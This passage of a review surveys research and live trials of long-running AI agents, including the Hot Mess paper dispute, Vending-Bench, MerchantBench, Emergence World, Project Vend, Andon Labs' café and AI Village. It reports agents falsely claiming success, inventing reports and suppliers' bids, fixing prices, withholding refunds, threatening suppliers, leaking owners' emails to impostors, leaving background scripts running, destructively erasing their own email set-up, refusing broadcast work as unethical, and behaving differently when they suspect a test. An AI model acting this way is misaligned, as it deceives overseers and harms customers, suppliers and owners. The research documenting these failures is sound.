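### The dispute over "incoherence"

In its original abstract, *The Hot Mess of AI* called its measure "incoherence" and argued that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The forum user RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the word suggests muddled behaviour, while the measure is only the share of error due to variance. By that measure, a model that rarely errs can be highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, and a broken program that always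 prints the same answer is perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the results could not support predictions about superintelligent systems.

In comments on RobertM's post, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI safety. They defended the paper itself, saying that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors less scattered and that the link between scattered errors and task length was extremely robust. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

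Another commenter considered the result trivial because harder tasks naturally cause more mistakes, but that isn't enough to explain the coding results. If an agent simply failed every test more often, p would fall and so would error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rises only if a larger share of the failures comes from tests that the agent passes on other runs.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) makes a stronger objection, that the questions themselves could explain why longer reasoning goes with more varied answers, whichever model is answering. A short argument may support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can make several seem plausible. The experiments show a correlation, but not that longer reasoning causes the variation.

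The measure also requires a correct answer, because bias is calculated against it. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure only how much the responses differed from each other. Those differences also grew with reasoning length, but nobody could tell how much of the variation was error. The same problem would arise with most decisions in running a shop.

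### Passes that did not repeat

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audited scores on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in fields such as finance and medicine. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 87 of the tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 all five times.

They also ran five models five times each on the same 50 tasks and graded each result as pass, partial credit or fail. The share of tasks with results in more than one category ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet 4.6. Among those tasks, the ones originally recorded as passes scored lower on average when repeated, and the ones recorded as failures scored higher. Over all tasks, the changes almost cancelled out. This pattern is what chance would produce, so anyone who adopts an agent after one impressive demonstration has probably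 seen a better run than is typical.

The instability rates are imprecise. In the 87-task experiment, 25% of Sonnet 4.6's tasks changed category. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks drawn from those 87 should have changed, but 23 did. Five runs can show that an agent is inconsistent, but they don't measure the rate very precisely.

Comparing two agents can take even more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six configurations ten times each, at two temperatures, on 500 programming tasks. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement in the success rate requires about nine runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Developers who test an agent only once before and once after changing its prompt can easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

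Sediqin and colleagues also checked whether an agent's closing message was true. They re-ran the grading programs and counted claims of success on work that had demonstrably failed, or claims that the output contradicted. They confirmed such claims on 17 of the 97 tasks for Claude Opus 5 and 55 for Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet 4.6's false claims were overclaims that involved no concrete defect. The audit does not show that the agents intended to deceive.

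A recorded pass counted as trusted only if the grader reproduced it, the answer came from traceable work, the closing message contained no serious false claims, and the result stayed in one category over five runs. Only 19 of 84 passes met all four conditions. The standard is strict, since it also rejected passes whose graders could not run offline. Without those passes, the figure is 19 of 74.

### Whether more capable agents will be consistent

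An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, so inconsistency might disappear as models improve, and some recent results support this. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, ran OpenAI's Astra at its low-effort setting five times on each of 50 tasks. Astra earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. Its outcome consistency would be 0.97 under the Princeton formula. Its failures were mostly predictable too, so a user who knew the six tasks could avoid assigning them to Astra.

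Sediqin and colleagues got different results when they applied their audit to Terminal-Bench, a harder set of 66 tasks for agents that work through a command line. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 27% of the tasks, passing in some runs and failing in others, and Claude Fable 5.1 had mixed results on 42%. Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of those in at least one later run.

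Newer versions were steadier than their predecessors on this benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol was at 30%, compared with 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5.5 was below Opus 5's 36%. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the runs came from public submissions whose harnesses the researchers didn't control. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 was less steady than Opus 5, at 38% compared with 22%.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be reliable, but argue that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Users likewise give better agents longer and vaguer tasks. Repeated runs produce mixed results on tasks that an agent can do only some of the time. A better model always succeeds at many of those tasks, but it also begins to succeed occasionally at tasks that were previously out of reach. Agents can therefore become reliable on a fixed set of tasks while remaining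 unreliable on the new ones people give them.

### When variety does no harm

Some variation doesn't matter. Yagubyan's agents could word a search or an email differently and still complete the task. In creative work, variety may be the goal. One commenter on RobertM's post, who uses language models for fiction, considers a lack of variance a serious problem and says a perfectly coherent model would be largely useless for that work. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and they let users of their measures leave out consistency of methods where it doesn't matter.

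Variety is also useful when someone can choose between the results. The agent that solved 11 hard planning problems at least once, but only one every time, would be far more valuable with a reliable way to identify the successful runs. If every run gave the same result, repeating the task would add nothing, because that result could be wrong. Choosing between runs also requires that the rejected ones haven't already changed anything.

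The case for tolerating variation is weaker when an agent acts directly. In Yagubyan's experiment, differences in the sequence of tools were associated with failure. They also make an agent harder to audit, because a reviewer who has approved one sequence knows little about the next. Differences in outcome can also be unfair. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and refuses it twice.

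An open-ended task usually includes some decisions where variation is welcome and others that require consistency. A shop owner may be pleased if the agent creates a different promotion each week, but will want it to apply the same refund policy to every customer.

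## Simulations in which agents run for months of simulated time

Researchers build simulated businesses to study open-ended work that lasts for months. Software stands in for the customers and suppliers, and a simulated day passes in minutes.

### A vending machine in 2025

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) was the first paper to show clearly how such long runs go wrong. Backlund and Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put each agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It could search the web, email wholesalers, check its storeroom and bank balance, and keep notes. It could also ask a second agent, which stood in for a human worker, to stock the machine, collect the cash and set prices.

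GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies using information about real wholesalers. A formula calculated each day's sales from prices, product variety, weekday, season and weather. Each tool call moved the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens. The model received only the latest 30,000 tokens at each step, so it had to look up anything older in its notes.

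None of the individual steps was hard, yet runs of the same model ended very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task reached $844. But Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of the five runs, and its worst result was $476, less than it started with. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, with a low of $369. Both models sold nothing in at least one run.

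Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed its stock order had arrived before it had. Failures in the experiment usually started this way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, although the goods could come later in the day. The goods weren't there, so the helper returned an error. Waiting for the delivery notice would have avoided the error.

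Instead, the agent searched the web for a support team that did not exist. It had also misread the rules, believing that it failed after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. It emailed an imaginary executive team and then announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, the agent, which still had $476, reported the charges to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that the matter was now one for law enforcement, and its final message was blank.

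In the three-state model's terms, the first error was harmless for days (b was small), but the agent almost never corrected it (r was close to zero). Its later steps were fairly sensible responses to a situation that did not exist. Other runs failed similarly. The worst o3-mini run also began with a delivery that had not arrived, and the agent later spent about 1,300 messages typing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which did nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, noticed hundreds of messages later that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, and then made some sales.

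### Whether a full context window was to blame

Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not explain the breakdowns. For each of the nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token context window filled up and old messages began to drop out. The correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. Sonnet continued selling for 51 days after its window filled, and Haiku stopped 24 days before.

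The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It is 0.81 among the eight models other than Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and would not have filled its window until day 111. The individual cases are more convincing. Haiku's early failures show that a breakdown can happen before the window fills, and Sonnet's long survival shows that a full window doesn't immediately cause one. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, a larger window made results worse, which fits the finding that models use details less well as the text gets longer.

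### Better scores and worse manners

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent again starts with $500, but every run covers a full simulated year and the score is the bank balance at the end. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Leaderboard scores are averages over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models in late September, with six runs each.

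| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the leading score in early 2026, at $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. That is still far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn.

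The collapses seen in 2025 no longer appear among the top models on the leaderboard. It lists GPT-6 Astra's average with a margin of ±$1,074. Even if that margin is a standard error, which would imply the widest spread, no run in the average can have ended below $10,000. The best model of 2025 did not reliably sell even one drink per run, although the two versions of the test are too different to compare scores directly.

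As the agents became competent, many began to cheat. Their instructions tell them to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". In the Arena version, where several agents run machines at the same location, it fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals, who were all buying drinks at $1.50, to agree to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids while reaching what was then a record average balance.

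This conduct hasn't steadily improved or worsened across successive models. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and found none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models. The model also earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier behaviour. The three models tested in September did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments as a written policy. A company that tested Opus 4.8 and then upgraded would have learned little from the test about how the next model would treat suppliers.

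It is unclear how much the cheating contributes to profit. Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, but Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. The agent is still pursuing the goal it was given when it cheats, so this isn't a breakdown like the message to the FBI. The problem is that nobody wrote down the limits. The average balance doesn't show whether an agent cheated, because the score counts a withheld refund as money earned.

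### Online shops with delayed bad news

Other simulations suggest that long runs still go wrong when the business is more complicated. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, simulates a year of running an online shop, using records of 98,843 real products. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash, a 1,000-yuan deposit and room for 50 products. It must pay the supplier as soon as an order comes in, but it receives the customer's money later. Refunds and bad reviews also come later, so the agent has to connect them with choices it made weeks earlier.

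The study tested eight models in two harnesses, with three runs of each combination. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in the Hermes harness, averaged about 59,000 yuan in final assets. Three people with no e-commerce experience averaged 218,000. A simple program that checked the shop daily and filled empty places from a market report made 24,000, outperforming six of the 16 combinations.

The Hermes harness, which adds code execution, planning and long-term memory to the basic loop, raised final assets by 53% on average. It nearly tripled Qwen3.7-Max's result but slightly reduced Kimi K2.6's. Qwen3.7-Max had a high average in Hermes, but its results varied widely. The standard deviation of its final assets was 55% of the mean, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the simpler harness.

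Many agents gradually stopped working. They had a chance to act every 12 simulated hours, and the human participants used every one. In their least active 30 days, the agents used between 11% and 99% of their chances, depending on the model and harness. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 turns, although it still had useful options. Inactivity alone doesn't explain why agents earned less than people, because GPT-5.6 Sol in the simpler harness made almost as many tool calls as the human participants but earned less than a fifth as much.

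False beliefs also lasted for months, as they had in the vending-machine runs. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, which was untrue in this simulation. Its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max recorded day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty places with 83 days left. It corrected the date only after the simulation continued past day 285. In both cases, the agent's memory system prolonged the error by preserving it as it would a useful fact.

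Some agents also still go bankrupt. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran an online shop for a simulated year five times, and four went bankrupt in some runs. Two GPT-5.5 runs failed as early as day 17, before any sales revenue had reached the account. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, about 14 times its starting money, but ranked 16th of 18 on avoiding fraud.

### Societies of agents

When several agents share an environment, each one also has to respond to what the others do. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The agents could visit more than 40 places, use over 120 tools, and pass laws with 70% of the vote. They had to earn energy to stay alive (Emergence AI, *EMERGENCE WORLD*). The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception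 and hoarding, but the agents still had working tools for stealing, punching and setting fires.

| Model in the town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate, with real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |
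| All four | 3 | 237 | Most votes, little agreement |

The crime totals for the Gemini and Grok towns come from heise's *Research simulation* and the news site Verdict. The totals cover only punches, thefts and arson, which makes the Claude town look better than it was. Akkil and colleagues compared the agents' messages with their account balances and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town, more than in any other, of an agent lying about its funds, usually by claiming to have nothing left while begging for money.

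The mixed town attracted attention because Claude agents broke rules there that they had kept when living only with each other. They committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Grok agents changed far more, and for the better, with crimes falling from 4.6% of their actions to 0.4%. Agents on the same model also differed widely within the mixed town. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, and the third committed three. Living with other models may well affect behaviour, but the published figures come from one run of each town. Emergence AI says repeated runs had the same broad outcomes with different numbers. It also used cheaper models rather than each developer's best.

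Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells agent systems to businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the results to argue for a "neuroformal" approach, which adds mathematically verified limits on what agents can do. A tool that blocks agents from starting fires is a firmer barrier than a written rule against arson. The study shows that written rules failed for some models, but it did not compare towns with and without such barriers, so it doesn't show that the proposed alternative would work in a real business.

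### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied cooperation on much shorter jobs, with far more repetition. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

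In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. It was therefore hard to predict how a model would behave in a team on one task from how it behaved alone or in a team on another.

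Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why. Agents in teams completed their own parts but less often tested the finished program, less often discovered that it missed patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams, and the difference fell to four points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the transcripts after being told how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

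The experiments with different team structures are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the structure themselves. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Combining a lead with a document was also the most reliable approach on the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. The experiments used only Claude models, so other developers' agents may respond differently.

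### What a simulated business leaves out

A simulation lets researchers change one condition and run the same year again. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, sales did not rise, because the agent often waited for the next day. Researchers could not rerun Project Vend, Anthropic's real shop, with the same customers and a different fee. Simulations also produce a complete transcript, which let Backlund and Petersson trace an agent's message to the FBI back to a delivery date it had misunderstood.

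But the customers in a simulation behave as its designers expected. In Vending-Bench, sales follow a formula, and customers don't invent new ways to talk the agent into a discount. Misconduct has only the consequences that the designers built in. MerchantBench does include fines and a shop rating that affects demand, but neither simulation includes lawsuits from suppliers. Agents that make a profit in a simulation may also fail to make one in a real business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had three leading models run 15 real online businesses, and all 15 lost money. A few days of trading can't be compared with a simulated year, though a real business does have to find its own customers.

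An agent may also recognise that it is in a simulation. It might then treat the exercise as a game and cheat a supplier that it would treat honestly in real life, or suspect that someone is grading its conduct and behave better than usual. These reactions bias the results in opposite directions, and researchers cannot always tell from a transcript which one occurred, because an agent can act on such a suspicion without writing it down.

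## Live trials of agents with real money, accounts and people

Since 2025, companies and researchers have given agents real shops, email accounts and research budgets to see how they perform. In one trial, customers asked an agent-run snack shop for tungsten cubes, and the shop lost money on them.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

Early in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The part of its instructions quoted in *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025) told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, gave rough limits on stock, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent had to choose the products, prices and suppliers itself.

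The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat system. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, played the wholesaler.

Anthropic reports that the agent did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone had asked for, and it refused to order harmful goods. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. It lost the most on metal cubes, which became popular after an employee asked for one as a joke. The agent quoted prices without researching them and sold the cubes for less than it had paid.

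Looking up the cost would have prevented the loss on the cubes, but the agent also made bad decisions when it had the facts. One customer questioned the agent's 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree to requests.

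On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

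The agent then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security, which never happened, where it was supposedly told that someone had modified it as a joke to think it was human. It then returned to normal work. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or why it ended. The agent's explanation was as false as its original claim, so anyone who checked only whether the shop was running again would have wrongly concluded that the agent had corrected its error.

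### Better tools, a procedure and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in the second phase. Losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London, though it still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

By then, Anthropic had moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It had also added a database of customers and orders, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a browser for checking prices and delivery times. Payment links let the agent collect money before it ordered anything. A person still had to approve every purchase.

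Anthropic says one of the most useful changes was using new prompts to make the agent research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. In the first phase, it had often replied with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, prices rose and waiting times grew, but the quotes became realistic. The agent could already search the web in the first phase but had quoted prices for the cubes without doing so, which suggests that access to data was not enough without a requirement to use it.

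A second agent, titled chief executive, helped less. It set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved about eight of every nine requests to treat a customer leniently. Some nights, the two agents exchanged ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, did better, perhaps because it had a clearly separate job.

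The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering a single business and replaced the model while it was adding tools. Andon Labs also bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to profit from cubes, and the employees who shopped there grew tired of pressing for discounts. To isolate the effect of the cost data, for example, Anthropic would have needed a second shop with the same model and similar customers but without that data.

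Better records could not prevent every mistake either. Both the shopkeeper and the chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was below California's minimum wage.

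### What the staff stopped

By August 2025, Andon Labs had AI agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. The agents used six different models and served more than 500 customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) puts total sales above $14,000, but says no agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, started a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. The agent was able to calculate what the happy hour would cost, but did so only after someone questioned whether the scheme was affordable. It found that the happy-hour orders would cost about $493,000 to fill and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for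 guidance and cancelled orders.

In another incident, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agents could see only users' display names. No order went through, because a person had to complete each purchase. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million.

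False statements were harder to stop. An agent on GPT-5 said it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart. No such script existed, but when an employee asked for details, the agent gave a name for it and a list of inputs. An agent on the small open model gpt-oss-20b could not find a safety inspection report, so it invented the findings and a link. It wrote in its reasoning that it had no such file and could not send email, but it told the employee that it had emailed the report. Andon Labs used other models to watch for misconduct, but to save money it had them read only short stretches of messages, and they often couldn't tell whether a statement was true.

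### A boutique, a café and four radio stations

The experiment grew into shops and cafés within a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told an agent called Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. It chose the stock and prices, while human employees served customers and filled the shelves. One early problem was that Luna ordered too many candles, as reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

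In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy, forgotten it, and needed a reminder before acting. According to a visitor's account summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), by September the shop had few customers and was losing money fast.

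The company's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona was instructed to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona started capably. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

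Mona did worse at daily ordering. It bought too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. By May, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window.

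Forgetting could explain repeat orders, but some of the other odd purchases look more like a poor grasp of how a kitchen works. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that in the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Mona also tried to replace fresh sandwich tomatoes, which spoiled too quickly, with 22.5 kg of canned ones.

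In May, Andon Labs hoped that the café's losses were mostly setup costs, but the café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that there were fewer than ten purchases on most days and that the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue on many days.

Andon Labs also gave four models a radio station each, with the same instructions. Each model received $20, according to Radio Online's *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities*. The stations soon sounded very different. Gemini kept pairing tragedies with pop songs, according to Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station*. A Business Insider article quoted by SWLing Post (2026) reports that Claude tried to quit on the grounds that broadcasting around the clock was unethical, while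 Grok struggled to get started. Because each model ran only one station, the differences could come from the models or from chance events early in each run that influenced later broadcasts.

### The AI Village

The AI Village gives agents goals that last for weeks and lets the public watch. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the others. Tekofsky reviews the first nine months in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* Between April and December, 19 models worked on 16 goals, each for 20 to 80 hours in total.

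The agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, with help from people in the chat. The organisers then closed the chat to humans. Working mostly by themselves, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment and attracted 98 subscribers to a newsletter in a week. Some of the work was poor. The experiment, for instance, had no control condition, so the agents could not test what they had set out to test.

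Models from early 2025 often lost track of the goal or the facts. While the agents were planning an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents accepted that the list existed, and each wasted more than eight hours on it. o3 also abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place, concluded that its computer had trapped it, and published a plea for help.

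Later models did better. GPT-5.2 did not invent resources or get sidetracked by spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro continued after setbacks. Part of the improvement may have come from the organisers, who rewrote the agents' guidance after failures and eventually removed o3. Claude models can be compared more directly because old and new ones worked on the same goals. In a chess tournament, Opus 4.5 completed 15 games and Sonnet 3.7 completed eight. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Sonnet 3.7 made eight.

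Even when they were more focused, the agents still made false claims and showed poor judgment. During the last three months, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting their projects. Most of the emails contained false claims, such as partnerships with charities that did not exist. Only dozens reached anyone, because the agents sent the rest to nonexistent addresses. When the organisers asked for acts of kindness, the agents sent strangers thank-you emails that some recipients considered spam. Gemini 3 Pro met the goal of emptying an inbox by archiving every message in it.

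Some later agents also assumed they were in a test. Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct date and added that it was the date "in this simulation". Live trials are therefore open to the same doubt as simulated businesses, because an agent dealing with real people may still act as if its actions have no consequences.

### Two weeks among researchers

Anthropic's shop had an obvious purpose and a limited set of tools. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a trial in February 2026 with far fewer limits. Six agents ran day and night on separate virtual machines, four with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. They used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging, files and scheduled jobs. They could use email, the chat service Discord and the command line, the last without restriction. Their memory was kept in text files, and they could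 edit both these files and their own instructions.

Each agent had an owner. Twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail. The agents rarely acted on their own initiative, although OpenClaw prompted them every 30 minutes to check for work. Even simple requests needed repeated correction. An agent told to "check your email and respond when appropriate" kept answering the same messages, because nobody had specified when a message no longer needed a reply. The instruction worked only after several days of revision, when the researchers limited replies to unread mail.

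In many failures, agents served people other than their owners. They ran commands and handed over files for almost anyone whose request looked harmless. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails from its owner's account. Another refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the complete email that contained it. When an impostor copied an owner's display name in an existing channel, the agent recognised the deception because the account number was different. In a new private channel, it accepted the same name without checking the number. The researchers suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in any channel.

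Agents also reported success when they had failed. One agreed to delete an email containing a stranger's secret, but had no tool for deleting email. After asking for confirmation, it erased its own email set-up and said the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the email software. Another agent moved a file for a researcher, then accepted a colleague's warning and said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new rule in the agent's memory files, so the agent may not have followed it in a later session.

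The researchers tried four ways of producing endless loops. In the first, an agent asked to watch its files until nothing changed sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In the second, the agent had to update a file and monitor it for changes. It started two background scripts with no stopping condition and declared the set-up complete. In the third, an agent mistook its own chat messages for those of a twin and posted its source code to compare, but it worked out its mistake in about six minutes.

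Finally, two agents were told to answer each other's messages with a comment and a question. They talked for about an hour and designed a system for coordinating their work that nobody had requested, then switched off the scheduled jobs that kept them talking. The scripts left in the background are the more troubling result, because a forgotten script is harder to notice than an ongoing conversation. People could misjudge such exchanges too. Before these tests, an owner shut down one agent to end what looked like a loop, then learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

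The agents handled other situations well. They refused to forge an email's sender, and one rejected more than 14 versions of a request that used fake system messages. The agent that had disclosed its owner's emails still refused to alter them by editing the server's files. Two agents worked together to download a research paper, adapting the method when it failed on one of their machines. When someone claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, they correctly suspected a trick. But they checked by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true.

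OpenClaw is not meant for several users, according to its security guidance, so using it that way in the trial made confusion about ownership more likely. Such confusion matters less for a personal assistant that only its owner can contact than for an agent in a shop or on a help desk, whose job is to talk to strangers.

### Ten weeks of research by one agent

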